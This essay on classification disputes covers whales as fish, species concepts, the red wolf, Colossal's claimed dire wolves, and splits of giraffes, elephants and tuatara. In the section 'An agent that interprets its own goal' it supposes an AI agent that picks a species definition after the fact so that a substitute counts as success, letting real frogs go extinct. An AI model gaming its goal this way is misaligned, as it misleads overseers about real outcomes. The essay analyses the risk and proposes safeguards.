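Common usage was less uniform than the quick verdict suggests. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Whales on trial* reports that the tanners wanted inspectors to check whale oil, but the merchants who testified had their own views on how to classify oils. Judd's side even found a whaling captain, Preserved Fish.

Judd asked for a new trial. Richard Riker, the presiding judge, delayed his answer because he knew the legislature was considering a new bill. The new law limited inspection to oil from fish livers. Riker took this as implicit confirmation that the old law had covered whale oil, and he refused the request. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators also amend laws to correct a reading they never wanted. Neither side had argued for the new law's limit. Inspection would have covered all oil from true fish under Mitchill's zoology, and whale oil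 as well under Van Ostrand's usage. Maurice resigned because he thought the office was now worth too little.

The zoology was fairly recent. Carl Linnaeus, the Swedish naturalist who founded modern classification, at first put whales with the fishes because of how they lived and swam, although he already knew that they had lungs and gave birth to live young. The French naturalist Mathurin-Jacques Brisson then gave whales a class of their own, and Linnaeus moved them in with the mammals because they suckle their young. Later dissections supported the move, but Linnaeus already knew the main facts when he made it. He had changed his mind about which facts should decide the classification. On LaPorte's view, earlier use of the word "fish" had left that question open.

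### Dupré's mammalian fish

Many people would still say the jury got it wrong. The neuroscientist Kieran Fox, in *The Social Cetaceans*, remarks that Judd was probably more interested in his profits than in the truth, but that he was right. The philosopher John Dupré, in *Are Whales Fish?*, argues that zoologists could not find out whether whales are fish, because "fish" is not a scientific term.

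The dictionary definition of a fish, a cold-blooded vertebrate with gills, looks scientific but doesn't fit every fish. Some tuna keep their bodies up to 20 degrees warmer than the water around them. One species of lungfish gets only a tenth of its oxygen through its gills, and Dupré doubts that it would stop being a fish if its descendants lost them altogether. The everyday word "whale" doesn't match a scientific category either. Most people don't call a dolphin a whale, because it is too small, yet dolphins are more closely related to the toothed whales than the toothed whales are to the baleen whales.

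Dupré concludes that everyday and scientific categories are largely independent, and that both can be sound. Onions may be a real class of plants for a cook making stew, even if botanists have no reason to group them together. "Mammal" is different, because ordinary speakers borrowed the word from zoology and zoologists settle what it covers. Whales are certainly mammals, but they can also be fish. Dupré suggests that teachers could call them "mammalian fish" to teach children that whales are warm-blooded and that "fish" is a loose word for animals that live in water.

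Dupré once argued that whales are still fish. He gave up that view because nearly all educated speakers now refuse to call them fish, and he thinks their usage determines what an everyday word means. It is slightly odd that, on his account, whales stopped being fish because people changed how they used the word, in the mistaken belief that scientists had made a discovery about fish.

No longer classing whales as fish may have affected what people value. Dupré observes that many people who would happily eat a tuna sandwich would be outraged by a whale steak, and that some who refuse to eat mammals will eat fish. He doesn't think these attitudes explain why whales were reclassified, since that happened long before many people worried about eating them. But the case illustrates how a value attached to a category can come to cover new animals when people redraw the category for other reasons.

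### When is a category legitimate?

In *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears*, the philosopher Henry Taylor (2019) tries to show how everyday categories can be as good as scientific ones without every category being equally good. He judges a system of categories by how well it serves its intended interest. A school photographer sorts children by height and a school cook sorts them by diet, and neither way is the only correct one.

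Taylor's biological example is a population of bears on Alaska's ABC islands that descends from female polar bears and male brown bears and can breed with both. To explain how the island bears came to have brown fur and the mitochondrial DNA of polar bears (which passes only from mother to young), a biologist has to treat them, polar bears and brown bears as one population that exchanges genes. A biologist who studies how bears adapt to their surroundings would group the island bears with brown bears and leave out polar bears, which live differently. Taylor thinks both groupings are legitimate because each helps to explain something.

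He rejects a system of categories in two situations:

- It fails to serve the interest it was meant for. Astrologers count the Sun and Moon as planets in order to predict people's lives, and the grouping doesn't help them do so.
- A rival system serves the same interest better. If sorting cancers by their molecular profile leads to better treatment than sorting them by organ, doctors should stop sorting them by organ for that purpose.

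He argues that "fish" fails this test. Biologists who classify large groups mostly use clades, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. Fish are not a clade, because the descendants of the first fish include frogs, birds and people. A group that leaves out some descendants gives an incomplete picture of how a trait was passed down. Taylor considers several other biological uses and finds that for each, "fish" is less helpful than a clade or no help at all. He infers that biologists have not shown that whales aren't fish. Similarly, the fact that "beautiful painting" isn't a scientific category doesn't show that *The Last Supper* isn't beautiful.

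He also rejects the everyday category of fish, because modern speakers excluded whales from it to agree with a scientific discovery that was never made. Whalers once counted whales as fish, but they needed to know about whales and gained nothing from a category that also contained herring.

The test is sensible, but Taylor's examples don't fully support his verdict on "fish". He admits that he hasn't considered every use, and one he omits is guessing what an unfamiliar living animal is like. Learning that the animal is a fish nearly settles whether it has gills or legs, while learning that it belongs to the smallest clade containing all fish does not, because that clade also contains every land vertebrate. A narrower clade, such as the ray-finned fishes, would be even more informative, but it leaves out sharks.

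He also leaves out the people who cared most about the word in 1818. A tanner who buys mixed oil, for example, has a use for a category that includes both cod and whales.

### Soares, Davis and the dolphins

A similar argument broke out in June 2021 between two writers on AI and rationality. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment non-profit, wrote on Twitter that it takes staggering mental gymnastics to believe that dolphins aren't fish. He was partly joking, and he later said he wasn't firmly on either side, but he seriously objected to people treating ancestry as the one true way to sort living things.

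Dolphins live in the sea, have fins and are shaped like fish. Soares thought a short, common word should group animals by visible features like these and leave ancestry to specialists. He saw little use in a word that includes lungfish and lampreys but not sea turtles. Ancestry, applied strictly, also doesn't support the usual view that dolphins aren't fish. Guppies and dolphins last shared an ancestor roughly 435 million years ago, and guppies and sharks roughly 473 million years ago, so any clade that includes both guppies and sharks also includes dolphins and camels.

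The programmer Zack Davis replied most fully in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*. He accepts that dolphins resemble fish in some ways, but says they resemble other mammals in many more, such as being warm-blooded, having eyelids and nursing their young. An animal's genome shapes many of its features, so related animals tend to be alike even in ways nobody has checked yet. Davis doesn't know how many bones a dolphin has, but he is confident that nearly all dolphins of one species have the same number. If people know only that an animal belongs to the category "finned animals that swim", they can infer little else about it.

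He puts the point in terms of probability. A blowhole is evidence that an animal is a dolphin, and therefore that it has flippers. Once someone knows that the animal is a dolphin, the blowhole gives them no further evidence about the flippers. Wentworth and Lorell call this property mediation.

Davis doesn't require a category to be a clade. He thinks it makes sense to group fish together and leave out land vertebrates, because land vertebrates evolved so many new features. Adding dolphins back in would group animals from distant branches because of a few similarities. He also denies that pedants invented the distinction after Darwin, since Aristotle had already listed fishes and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) as separate groups.

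Soares and Davis disagree mainly about which predictions an ordinary speaker needs. Neither denies that dolphins have fins and nurse their young. Whether ancestry predicts more features than habitat does is a factual question, and Davis has much the better case. He grants that someone who only watches nature documentaries may need nothing beyond "finned animals that swim", but he thinks that people with more at stake, such as vets, will want categories based on causes. Similarly, a runner with a painful ankle needs to know whether the cause is a sprain or a fracture.

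That is a good argument for an agent that doesn't yet know what decisions it will face, because a category that predicts many things is more likely to predict the one that turns out to matter. It is a weaker argument about what to value, because counting features treats them all alike, much as de Blanc's measure of fit treated all squares alike, and a person may care about only one or two features. A fishing crew needs both groupings: it can infer from habitat that a net set for tuna may also catch dolphins, and from ancestry that the dolphins will drown if they can't reach the surface.

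An agent can keep both categories in its world-model and use whichever one helps, so it doesn't have to decide whether Soares or Davis is right. It has to choose between the categories only when someone gives it an instruction containing the word "fish".

### Going back to the purpose

The New York law was such an instruction, and one way to apply it is to ask what it was for. If the legislature wanted to protect buyers from bad oil, the jury needed to know about oil and the people who sold it. One witness had known of frauds in whale oil, and Van Ostrand's trade used whale oil mixed with other kinds. Those are equally good reasons to inspect whale oil whether or not whales are fish.

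This worked because people could still find out what the law was for. Gideon Lee, the tanner who had first called for it, testified in court that he had meant it to cover whales. A court fifty years later could not have asked him. Designers who give an agent a goal could avoid this problem by recording the reason along with the category, for instance "inspect fish oil, because dealers are selling adulterated oil to tanners".

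Recording one reason for a law may not be enough if the law had several. Lee spoke for himself, and the legislators who voted for the law may also have wanted to spare merchants needless expense. Suppose that inspecting whale oil would prevent $600 of fraud a year and cost merchants $1,000. An inspector who knew only that the law was meant to stop fraud would inspect the oil, while one who knew about both aims might not. The legislature's second law left whale oil out, which may mean that its members weighed the aims differently from Lee. Taylor considers a similar problem, in which one system of categories serves more purposes and its rival serves more important ones. He would say that it is indeterminate which to prefer, but an inspector would still have to decide whether to inspect the oil.

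Following a law's purpose can also extend the law too far. Linseed oil can be contaminated too, and an inspector guided only by the aim of protecting the public might fine people who sold it. Nobody would have called linseed oil "fish oil", so those sellers would have had no warning. This is a good reason for the lawyers' appeal to common usage, since merchants can find out how their customers use a word more easily than what a legislator had in mind. An agent could respect this by using the purpose only to choose between readings that ordinary speakers would accept. In 1818, some speakers counted whale oil as fish oil and others didn't, so it was proper to use the purpose to choose between those readings.

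Sometimes the purpose of an instruction doesn't settle what a disputed word means, because the purpose is stated using that word. Suppose the founder of a marine reserve asks a machine to keep boats and predators away so that the fish in the bay can live undisturbed. Then a group of dolphins arrives. If dolphins count as fish, the machine should protect them, and if they don't, it should keep them out as predators. The founder didn't say whether "fish" includes dolphins.

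This is likely to happen whenever people value something for its own sake. Some of the people Dupré describes, who eat fish but not mammals, may be trying to avoid killing intelligent animals. That reason would apply to whales however they were classified, and to any fish that turned out to be intelligent. Others may care about mammals with no further reason that could settle a doubtful case. The founder of the reserve may care about fish in the same way. The machine would then have to ask her which animals she meant, and she may never have thought about dolphins.

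## Red wolves and dire wolves: choosing among species concepts

The founder of the marine reserve could have avoided the word "fish" by giving the machine a list of species to protect. "Species" is a scientific term, but biologists have more than twenty definitions of it in serious use, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*. Charles Darwin told a friend in 1856 that naturalists' disagreements over the word came from "trying to define the indefinable".

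Biologists call these definitions species concepts, and the choice among them has mattered for two North American wolves. Scientists have argued for decades over whether red wolves, which survive in North Carolina, are a species. In 2025, a company announced that it had brought back dire wolves, which died out more than 10,000 years ago.

### What each concept counts as evidence

The biological species concept, which the zoologist Ernst Mayr made famous, defines a species as a group whose members can have fertile offspring with one another but rarely or never with outsiders. To use it, biologists look at which animals mate in the wild, whether their young are fertile, and how often genes pass between groups. The concept is hard to apply to fossils, and it doesn't apply to organisms that reproduce without sex, which include most microbes.

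Phylogenetic species concepts define a species by ancestry. In one version, a species is a group with an ancestry that no other group shares. In another, it is the smallest group that biologists can reliably tell apart by some inherited trait. Biologists use such traits as evidence, along with family trees they reconstruct from DNA. A small, isolated population can qualify fairly easily, so biologists usually recognise more species under these concepts than under Mayr's.

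The ecological species concept groups organisms by niche, such as what they eat, where they live and which pressures of natural selection keep them alike. The morphological species concept groups them by bodily form. A biologist needs only specimens to apply it, so it suits fossils, but form can mislead. A caterpillar and a butterfly may be the same animal at two ages, and distantly related animals with similar habits can evolve to look alike.

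In *A Unified Concept of Species and Its Consequences for the Future*, the zoologist Kevin de Queiroz (2005) argues that all these concepts share the idea that a species is a lineage (a line of populations connected by descent) that evolves separately from other lineages. After two populations separate, they may come to look different, take up different ways of life and lose the ability to interbreed, but these changes can happen at different times, and some may never happen. Each rival concept treats one of these changes as essential, while de Queiroz treats them all as evidence that the lineages have separated. In *Ernst Mayr and the modern concept of species*, he argues that a species may lack even reproductive isolation, which Mayr required.

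Suppose the lowland and mountain frogs still have fertile young together when kept in the same tank. A biologist who relies on breeding tests would count one species, and a biologist who relies on mating calls would count two. De Queiroz would ask whether the two populations are evolving separately in the wild, and would use both the calls and the breeding test to find out.

Pluralists such as Dupré and the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Marc Ereshefsky reply that evolution produces several kinds of group and that no single kind is the real species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to doubt that de Queiroz has united the competing species concepts. First, a follower of Mayr who says that asexual organisms don't form species is making a claim about what species are, and more evidence about lineages wouldn't change it. Second, biologists need some way to tell when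 one lineage has become two, and they usually look at breeding, ancestry or ecology, the same criteria they disagreed about originally.

The second objection is strong for populations that have only partly separated, but it doesn't make all definitions equally good. Pluralists ask whether a concept's assumptions are testable and consistent with the rest of biology. Mayr's concept, for instance, assumes that interbreeding holds lineages together, which biologists can check.

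If de Queiroz is right, conflicting criteria are like two thermometers that give different readings, and an agent whose job is to protect species should gather more evidence. If the pluralists are right, the conflict may remain even when all the evidence is in, and someone will have to decide which kind of group the agent should protect.

### The red wolf

Red wolves once lived from Texas to Pennsylvania, according to Scientific American's *Did Scientists Actually De-Extinct the Dire Wolf?*. Hunting and habitat loss left only a remnant on the Gulf Coast, where they ran short of mates and bred with coyotes. In the 1970s, federal biologists trapped more than 400 wolf-like animals there and used their skulls, size and howls to pick out the red wolves. Fourteen of these founded the captive population. The biologists therefore used form to decide which animals would carry on the species, whatever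 species concept biologists have applied to it since.

In 2016, the geneticist Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues compared whole genomes and concluded that the red wolf was a mixture of coyote and grey wolf, with about three-quarters of its ancestry from coyotes. Other geneticists replied that the data also fitted a different history, in which red wolves were an old lineage, closely related to coyotes, that mixed with them later. Living red wolves would have a lot of coyote-like DNA under either history. But if the red wolf is an old lineage, the wolves that lived in the Southeast before coyotes spread there should already have had distinctive DNA.

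The concepts give different verdicts on this animal, and the dispute about its origin affects mainly one of them:

| Concept | Evidence about the red wolf | Is it a species? | Does its origin matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interbreeding | It has fertile young with coyotes, especially when mates are scarce. | No on a strict reading, yes on one that tolerates some mixing | Little |
| Shared ancestry | Its DNA is mixed, and geneticists dispute how it became so. | Yes if it is an old lineage, doubtful if it is a recent cross | Yes |
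| Ecological role | It hunts deer and smaller animals, in country where coyotes now do much the same. | Unclear | Little |
| Form | It is between a coyote and a grey wolf in size. | Yes, if typical differences are enough | Little |

In 2018, Congress told the US Fish and Wildlife Service to obtain an independent assessment, according to Wolfwatcher's *Evaluating the Taxonomic Status of the Mexican Gray Wolf* (2019). The National Academies, which advise the government on science, appointed a panel to consider whether the historic red wolf was a distinct species, whether today's red wolves are distinct from coyotes and grey wolves, and whether they descend from the historic ones. The National Academies' *Current Evidence Supports Classification of Red Wolf as a Distinct Species* (2019) reports that the panel found enough evidence to support classifying the red wolf as a distinct species. DNA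 from more historic specimens could change this finding, according to *Mexican Gray Wolf Is a Valid Subspecies of Gray Wolf* (2019).

The panel's concept of a species affected its conclusion about the red wolf. The National Academies' *Evaluating the Taxonomic Status of the Mexican Gray Wolf and the Red Wolf* (2019) describes members of a species as sharing an evolutionary history and an evolutionary path into the future, which is close to de Queiroz's concept of a separately evolving lineage. A panel that strictly applied Mayr's criterion of reproductive isolation could have accepted the same evidence and concluded that the red wolf is not a species.

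The red wolf could have qualified for federal protection even if the panel had classified it as a subspecies. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 defines "species" to include subspecies and, among vertebrates, distinct population segments. Federal policy defines such a segment as a population that is separate from the rest of its species and significant to it. The Mexican grey wolf is a subspecies, and the government lists it as endangered alongside the red wolf (ASU News, 2019).

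A finding that the red wolf was merely a hybrid would have put its protection at greater risk. The Act doesn't mention hybrids. In 1990 the Fish and Wildlife Service withdrew its policy against protecting them, and in 1996 it proposed a replacement that it never completed. Officials could have tried to protect the red wolf as a distinct population segment, but a segment has to belong to some species. If that species was the coyote, they would have had to explain why one population of a very common animal needed protection.

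The red wolf is still in danger for reasons that have little to do with definitions. The government began releasing captive-bred wolves in North Carolina in 1987, and at least 130 lived in the wild in 2011. Shootings and policy changes then reduced them to as few as seven. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Four Litters of Wild Red Wolf Pups Born in North Carolina* (2026) reports 22 adults in the wild in July 2026, with 12 to 16 surviving pups from that year's four litters.

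### Twenty edits to a grey wolf

On 7 April 2025, Colossal Biosciences, a biotechnology company in Dallas, announced the "rebirth" of the dire wolf. Its scientists had recovered DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old skull and compared it with grey wolf DNA. They edited grey wolf cells at 20 sites in 14 genes, put the cells' DNA into egg cells, and had dogs carry the embryos. Three pups resulted, none with DNA taken directly from a dire wolf. Fifteen of the edits copy dire wolf variants. The other five came from mutations in dogs and grey wolves, according to the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne (*Colossal reverses course AGAIN, now says that it did indeed bring back*, Why Evolution Is True, 2025).

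Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief science officer, said the company was using a morphological species concept. The edits affect visible features such as size, coat and skull shape. She said the company didn't need a perfect genetic copy and wanted "functional versions of extinct species".

Colossal says that dire wolves and grey wolves share 99.5 percent of their DNA. A geneticist points out in Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* that the remaining half a percent amounts to about 12,235,000 differences. Colossal's twenty edits would cover about one in 600,000 of them. This comparison is a little unfair, because many differences in DNA have no effect on the animal. But Colossal states in *Is Colossal’s Dire Wolf Really a Dire Wolf?* that the differing half a percent is "precisely what Colossal has restored", which is false by its own count of the edits.

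The pups fit the other species concepts poorly. They descend from grey wolves, while dire wolves belonged to a much older lineage. Nobody can test whether the pups would breed with dire wolves, and with so few genetic edits they could probably still breed with grey wolves. Dire wolves hunted large animals that no longer exist, and the pups live on a reserve.

Form was also a doubtful choice for this animal, because scientists already knew that its resemblance to grey wolves was a poor guide to its ancestry. Scientists once thought dire wolves and grey wolves were close relatives because their skeletons are so similar, but a 2021 study that Shapiro co-authored used DNA to show that they were not. The two had evolved similar bodies separately because they lived in similar ways.

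The company's claim is weak even when judged by form. The Canid Specialist Group of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), the leading expert body on wild dogs and wolves, replied within two weeks with *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025), which concludes that the animals are not dire wolves. The group saw no evidence that the pups resembled dire wolves or even differed in form from grey wolves, and added that knowledge of dire wolves' appearance and behaviour is limited because they are extinct. Coyne gives the coat as an example. The pups are white, but nobody knows whether dire wolves were, and some researchers think they were reddish-brown.

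Colossal Biosciences' *Alignment of Colossal’s Dire Wolf De-Extinction Project with IUCN SSC Guiding Principles* makes the more modest claim that the project meets the IUCN's principles for creating a "proxy", a substitute for an extinct species that benefits conservation, for instance by restoring a lost ecological function. The specialists rejected this too, because the pups have no niche to fill. Grey wolves already occupy the dire wolf's old place, with different prey.

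### The company's later statements

In May 2025, Shapiro told *New Scientist* that the animals were "grey wolves with 20 edits" and that Colossal had said so from the start. A Colossal spokesperson then told Live Science that with those edits the company had brought back the dire wolf, and added that species are "ultimately a human construct" and that other scientists could call the animals whatever they wanted. Shapiro had made a similar point earlier, saying of species concepts that "everybody can disagree and everyone can be right".

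This is partly reasonable. Pluralists also think two biologists can classify an animal differently without either making a mistake, and Colossal was open about the number of edits. But even under the species concept the company chose, the pups count as dire wolves only if they look like dire wolves, and whether they do is a factual question.

Colossal ends its question-and-answer page by declaring "They are Dire Wolves". It lists four species concepts, notes that none is universally accepted, and treats this as support for its position. This is a poor argument, because the lack of an agreed definition is not evidence that an animal meets any particular one. Colossal also says on the page that independent scientists have largely affirmed the work, but the two people it quotes are a scientific adviser to the company and one of its co-founders.

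The company had a lot to gain from calling its animals dire wolves. Editing a grey wolf is impressive, but reversing an extinction would be unprecedented. Scientific American's *This Company Claimed to ‘De-extinct’ Dire Wolves. Then the Fighting Started* puts the company's value at around $10 billion.

US officials took up the claim at once. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, whose department administers the Endangered Species Act for land animals, welcomed the revival of the dire wolf in a statement that Colossal Biosciences displays on its website. He credited American greatness to "innovation—not regulation" and called for celebrating removals from the endangered list instead of additions. The canid specialists had warned that if people believe technology can reverse extinction, they may see less need to protect surviving animals and habitats.

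SEJ's *Trump Admin Moves to Preserve Cells and DNA of Imperiled Species* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government and Colossal announced a partnership to store cells, tissue and DNA from threatened and endangered species. Such a store could help living species whether or not Colossal's wolves count as dire wolves. The following month, the Interior Department cancelled a rule meant to protect species found to be threatened, according to ABC News' *US cancels automatic protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions* (2026). The dire wolf claim did not necessarily cause this decision, since the department had cancelled a similar rule in 2019, years before Colossal existed.

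Colossal announced two more pups on 1 December 2026. Kluger (2026), in *Two New Dire Wolf Puppies Boost Colossal Biosciences' Quest to Bring Back*, reports that they were born in September and October and that the chief executive called them a meaningful step for "de-extinction science". The scientists edited the same genes as before, but in cells from a different grey wolf. Outside experts still describe the animals as genetically modified grey wolves, according to National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals About the Future* (2026).

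The company now hopes to build a population that breeds on its own, ideally with DNA from 50 wolves. If it succeeded and kept the animals apart from other wolves for long enough, they might become a separately evolving lineage. De Queiroz could then count them as a species, but as a new one descended from grey wolves.

### May values decide between concepts?

Many twentieth-century philosophers would have said that Colossal went wrong by letting its interests influence a scientific choice. They held that scientists should judge hypotheses only by epistemic values, such as accuracy and generality, which concern how well a theory describes the world. Moral and social aims should play no part, even if scientists never fully manage to exclude them. Philosophers call this the value-free ideal.

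Some biologists openly consider practical consequences when choosing a species concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Richard Frankham and colleagues that conservationists should prefer Mayr's concept to phylogenetic ones. Phylogenetic concepts recognise more species, many with small populations that are less likely to survive, so limited funds would be spread too thinly. Robert Attenborough prefers a phylogenetic concept for mosquitoes because it better distinguishes species that look the same. Only some of those species may carry malaria, so the finer classification could save lives.

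These recommendations conflict only if biologists must use one concept for every purpose. A pluralist can accept both, much as Taylor accepted two groupings of the Alaskan bears.

There is still good reason for caution, because governments use lists of species to decide what to protect. If taxonomists have already shortened a list because money is scarce, officials who ration money by that list count the shortage twice and can't see what the taxonomists left out. Accepting the longer list and setting priorities within it could also address Frankham's concern about funding.

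A purpose can be a legitimate reason to choose one species concept over another, but it isn't evidence that a particular animal fits that concept. Attenborough's aim of controlling malaria is a reason to look for finer differences between mosquitoes, but it doesn't show that any two mosquitoes differ. It also helps if people choose the concept before they know how it will classify the animal in question, and apply it even when they dislike the result. Colossal, for example, would have to accept that a dog breeder who produced a convincing copy of a red wolf had produced a red wolf.

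Conservationists can fail this test too, since someone who wants to keep the red wolf on the endangered list has a motive to look for whichever concept makes it a species. But Congress sent the question about the red wolf to an outside panel, while Colossal answered the question about its own pups. The red wolf also existed before anyone asked whether it was a species, so nobody could shape the animal to suit the answer. Colossal could choose the concept, decide which traits mattered under it, and then edit those traits into a grey wolf.

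### An agent that interprets its own goal

Applying the dire wolf dispute to artificial agents is an extrapolation, since nobody in it was discussing them. An agent that pursues a goal and also decides what the goal's terms mean is in Colossal's position, and may find it easier to change a term's meaning than to do the work the goal requires.

In the frog example, dividing the money (plan B) gave a far better chance that both species would survive than spending it all on the marshes (plan A). An agent that adopted a species concept based on form could follow plan A, let the mountain frogs die out, and edit some lowland frogs to have the mountain frogs' colours and calls. If the editing were sure to work, the agent would put the chance that "both species survive" at 99 percent, the same as for the lowland frogs alone. It would therefore prefer plan A, although the real mountain frogs would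 probably be extinct.

An agent could do this without being dishonest, reporting every edit, as Colossal did, and citing a species concept that biologists use. The problem is choosing the concept after seeing which one is easiest to satisfy. Suppose each of twenty concepts has a 10 percent chance of wrongly including a given substitute. If the agent fixes one concept in advance, the chance of a false success is 10 percent. If it can pick any of the twenty afterwards, and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Real species concepts overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still be above 10 percent unless their errors all coincided.

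Designers could fix one concept in advance, but then the agent would have to keep using it even if biologists found a better one. They could have someone else judge, as Congress did, which works as long as the agent can't influence the judge. Or they could require the agent to satisfy every reasonable concept. That would rule out the edited frogs, but if the same rule decided what to protect, it would exclude the red wolf, which doesn't count as a species under a strict reading of Mayr's concept.

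The agent could instead use different standards for different decisions. It would protect a population if it qualified as a species under any reasonable concept, but claim to have saved or restored a species only if the animals qualified under every applicable concept. The red wolf would keep its protection, and the agent would not count the pups in Colossal's reserve as a reversed extinction. The lenient standard would make protection more expensive, which is Frankham's worry, so the agent would still need to prioritize its spending.

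Another Colossal project would test such a rule. Colossal Biosciences' *Why De-Extinction Is Good* reports the birth of four "ghost" wolves from a group of Gulf Coast canids that carry some of the old red wolf's DNA. They may help the red wolf recover, because every captive red wolf descends from a few founders and the Gulf Coast animals could have genes those founders lacked. An agent following the rule could protect the ghost wolves for that reason, but it would not add them to the 22 wild adults when reporting the number of red wolves.

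## Giraffes, elephants and tuatara: protection after species are split or merged

Biologists have split or merged many protected species, and there are records of what happened to some of the animals afterwards. In 2021, the IUCN began assessing African elephants as two species, and in 2025 it recognised four species of giraffe. Biologists classified the tuatara, a lizard-like reptile found only in New Zealand, as two species in 1990 and as one again about twenty years later.

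### Two elephants

The IUCN's Red List grades threatened species as Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered, in order of increasing extinction risk. It listed the African elephant as a single Vulnerable species until 25 March 2021. That day, following new genetic evidence, IUCN's *African elephant species now Endangered and Critically Endangered* (2021) listed the savanna elephant as Endangered and the forest elephant, now treated as a separate species, as Critically Endangered. Forest elephants had declined by more than 86 percent in 31 years and savanna elephants by at least 60 percent in 50 years, according to Dzanga-Sangha's *African elephant under pressure* (2021).

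The split probably made no difference to the savanna elephant's grade, although both elephants ended up in a worse category. Under the IUCN's rules, a species whose decline is continuing counts as Vulnerable if it has lost 30 percent of its numbers over three generations, Endangered at 50 percent and Critically Endangered at 80 percent. The percentage decline of a whole population lies between those of its two parts. If forest elephants also fell by at least 60 percent over the full 50 years, the undivided species did too, and the same figures would have made it Endangered. The split did matter for the forest elephant, because assessors no longer averaged its steeper decline with that of the more numerous savanna elephant.

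Conservation groups hoped the change would bring more help. WWF said the potential benefit of classifying the elephants separately could not be overstated, because the two species face different challenges. It asked donors and governments for more support in *New Endangered and Critically Endangered status of African elephants* (2021). These statements came out with the announcement, so they are evidence of what conservationists expected, not of what the split achieved. The IUCN can also assess subspecies and separate populations, so it could have drawn attention to forest elephants without calling them a species.

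### Four giraffes

Biologists had treated all giraffes as one species since 1758. On 21 August 2025, the IUCN's giraffe specialists recognised four species instead: the northern, reticulated, Masai and southern giraffe. They drew on DNA from thousands of animals in 21 countries and on a study of skulls, according to Good Morning America (2025). IUCN's *An Evaluation of the Taxonomic Status of Giraffe (Giraffa spp.)* (2025) commits the specialists to reviewing new evidence and changing the classification again if necessary.

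Mongabay's *Giraffe is now officially four species* notes that the giraffe, when classified as a single species, had been listed as Vulnerable since its last assessment in 2016. Biologists had yet to assess each new species when the IUCN announced the split, but Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that preliminary data suggested three of the four were threatened.

Splitting a species can strengthen the case for protecting some animals and weaken it for others. Before 2025, southern giraffes belonged to a species listed as Vulnerable, whatever the state of their own population. After the split, they were a separate species that may not be threatened. A government that wanted fewer restrictions on trade in southern giraffes could then argue that the threatened giraffes belonged to other species.

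### The tuatara, split and merged

The tuatara is the only survivor of an order of reptiles. The naturalist Walter Buller described a second species, *Sphenodon guntheri*, in the 1870s, but New Zealand's scientists and officials went on treating all tuatara as one species. Two German reptile experts recognised the second species in their publications from the 1950s onwards. NZSM Online reports that the IUCN used their work for every other reptile but still listed only one species of tuatara.

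Daugherty, Cree and colleagues (1990), in *Neglected taxonomy and continuing extinctions of tuatara (Sphenodon)*, revived Buller's species based on genetic and bodily differences. A few hundred of these animals survived on North Brother, a small island in Cook Strait. The paper warned that classification largely determines which endangered animals get priority, and that neglecting a distinct group may lead to its extinction. The ecologist Robert May made the same point in his *Nature* commentary "Taxonomy as Destiny". The tuatara became the standard example of a species put at risk by bad taxonomy.

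The split did affect management. In 1995, conservationists moved 68 of the rarer North Brother tuatara to a second island, Titi, so that a single fire or rat invasion could not kill them all. The Red List graded the North Brother species Vulnerable in 1996, while the common species counted as low risk. Carr (2005), in *Tuatara (Sphenodon punctatus)*, described both species as subjects of intensive conservation efforts.

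Then Hay, Sarre and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic diversity and taxonomy*, examined 26 populations using two further kinds of DNA evidence and reanalysed the older enzyme data, which had provided much of the support for the split. The North Brother animals' mitochondrial DNA was close to that of other Cook Strait tuatara, and their unusual enzymes could have come from chance changes in a very small population. Hay and colleagues recommended treating tuatara as a single species with distinctive and important geographic variants. RepFocus, an online checklist of reptiles, now lists *S. guntheri* as another name for the common tuatara.

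The merger makes the tuatara a weaker warning, since the neglected species was probably not a separate species. It was also never clear that the old classification had caused much harm. New Zealand had protected all tuatara by law since 1895, and they survived only on islands without introduced mammals, which suggests that rats were a greater danger than misclassification. Even if the split was a mistake, it helped the North Brother tuatara by giving them a second home. The merger was no reason to take that home away, because anyone who wanted to preserve the variety among tuatara would still want both islands' populations to survive.

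### Ten units per species

The three cases show the risk of attaching a fixed value to each species. Suppose a conservation plan gives 10 units of value to every species it keeps alive. Giraffes would have been worth 10 units on 20 August 2025 and 40 units two days later, although the animals themselves had not changed. Tuatara would have gone from 10 units to 20 in 1990 and back to 10 after the merger.

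If the budget is fixed, a split also takes value away from other animals. Suppose a plan divides 120 units equally among 12 species, including the giraffe, so each gets 10. When the giraffe is split into four species, the list grows to 15 and each species gets 8. Giraffes now get 32 units instead of 10, and the other 11 species share 88 instead of 110.

Two other rules are less sensitive to the number of named species. A plan could value individual animals, for instance at one unit for every 14,000 giraffes, so that 140,000 giraffes would score 10 units however they were classified. Or it could value separate evolution, as conservation biologists do when they add up the lengths of the branches on a family tree. Suppose the giraffe lineage is 10 million years old and divided into four branches a million years ago. As one species, giraffes score 10 million years. Splitting them into four species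 raises the score to 13 million, with 9 million for the shared trunk and 1 million for each branch.

| Rule | Giraffes as one species | Giraffes as four species |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units per species | 10 | 40 |
| Equal shares of 120 units | 10 | 32 |
| One unit per 14,000 animals | 10 | 10 |
| One unit per million years of separate evolution | 10 | 13 |

The rule based on animals is perfectly stable, but it doesn't reflect what biologists learned. If the rarest giraffe species has 7,000 members, its extinction counts as a loss of half a unit, the same as losing 7,000 giraffes of the most common species. The rule based on evolution is better because it counts that extinction as a loss of one unit, and it gives a split a large effect only if the new species have been separate for a long time. The tuatara's lineage has been separate from all other living reptiles for about 250 million years.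 If the two kinds of tuatara had parted a million years ago, recognising both would have raised their score from 250 to 251, whereas counting species doubled it.

However, a plan's total should sometimes change after a split. Someone who gave giraffes 10 units when she thought they were all alike may reasonably care more about them once she learns that they include four old lineages. But she would be raising the total because of what she learned about the giraffes, and that doesn't imply a total of 40.

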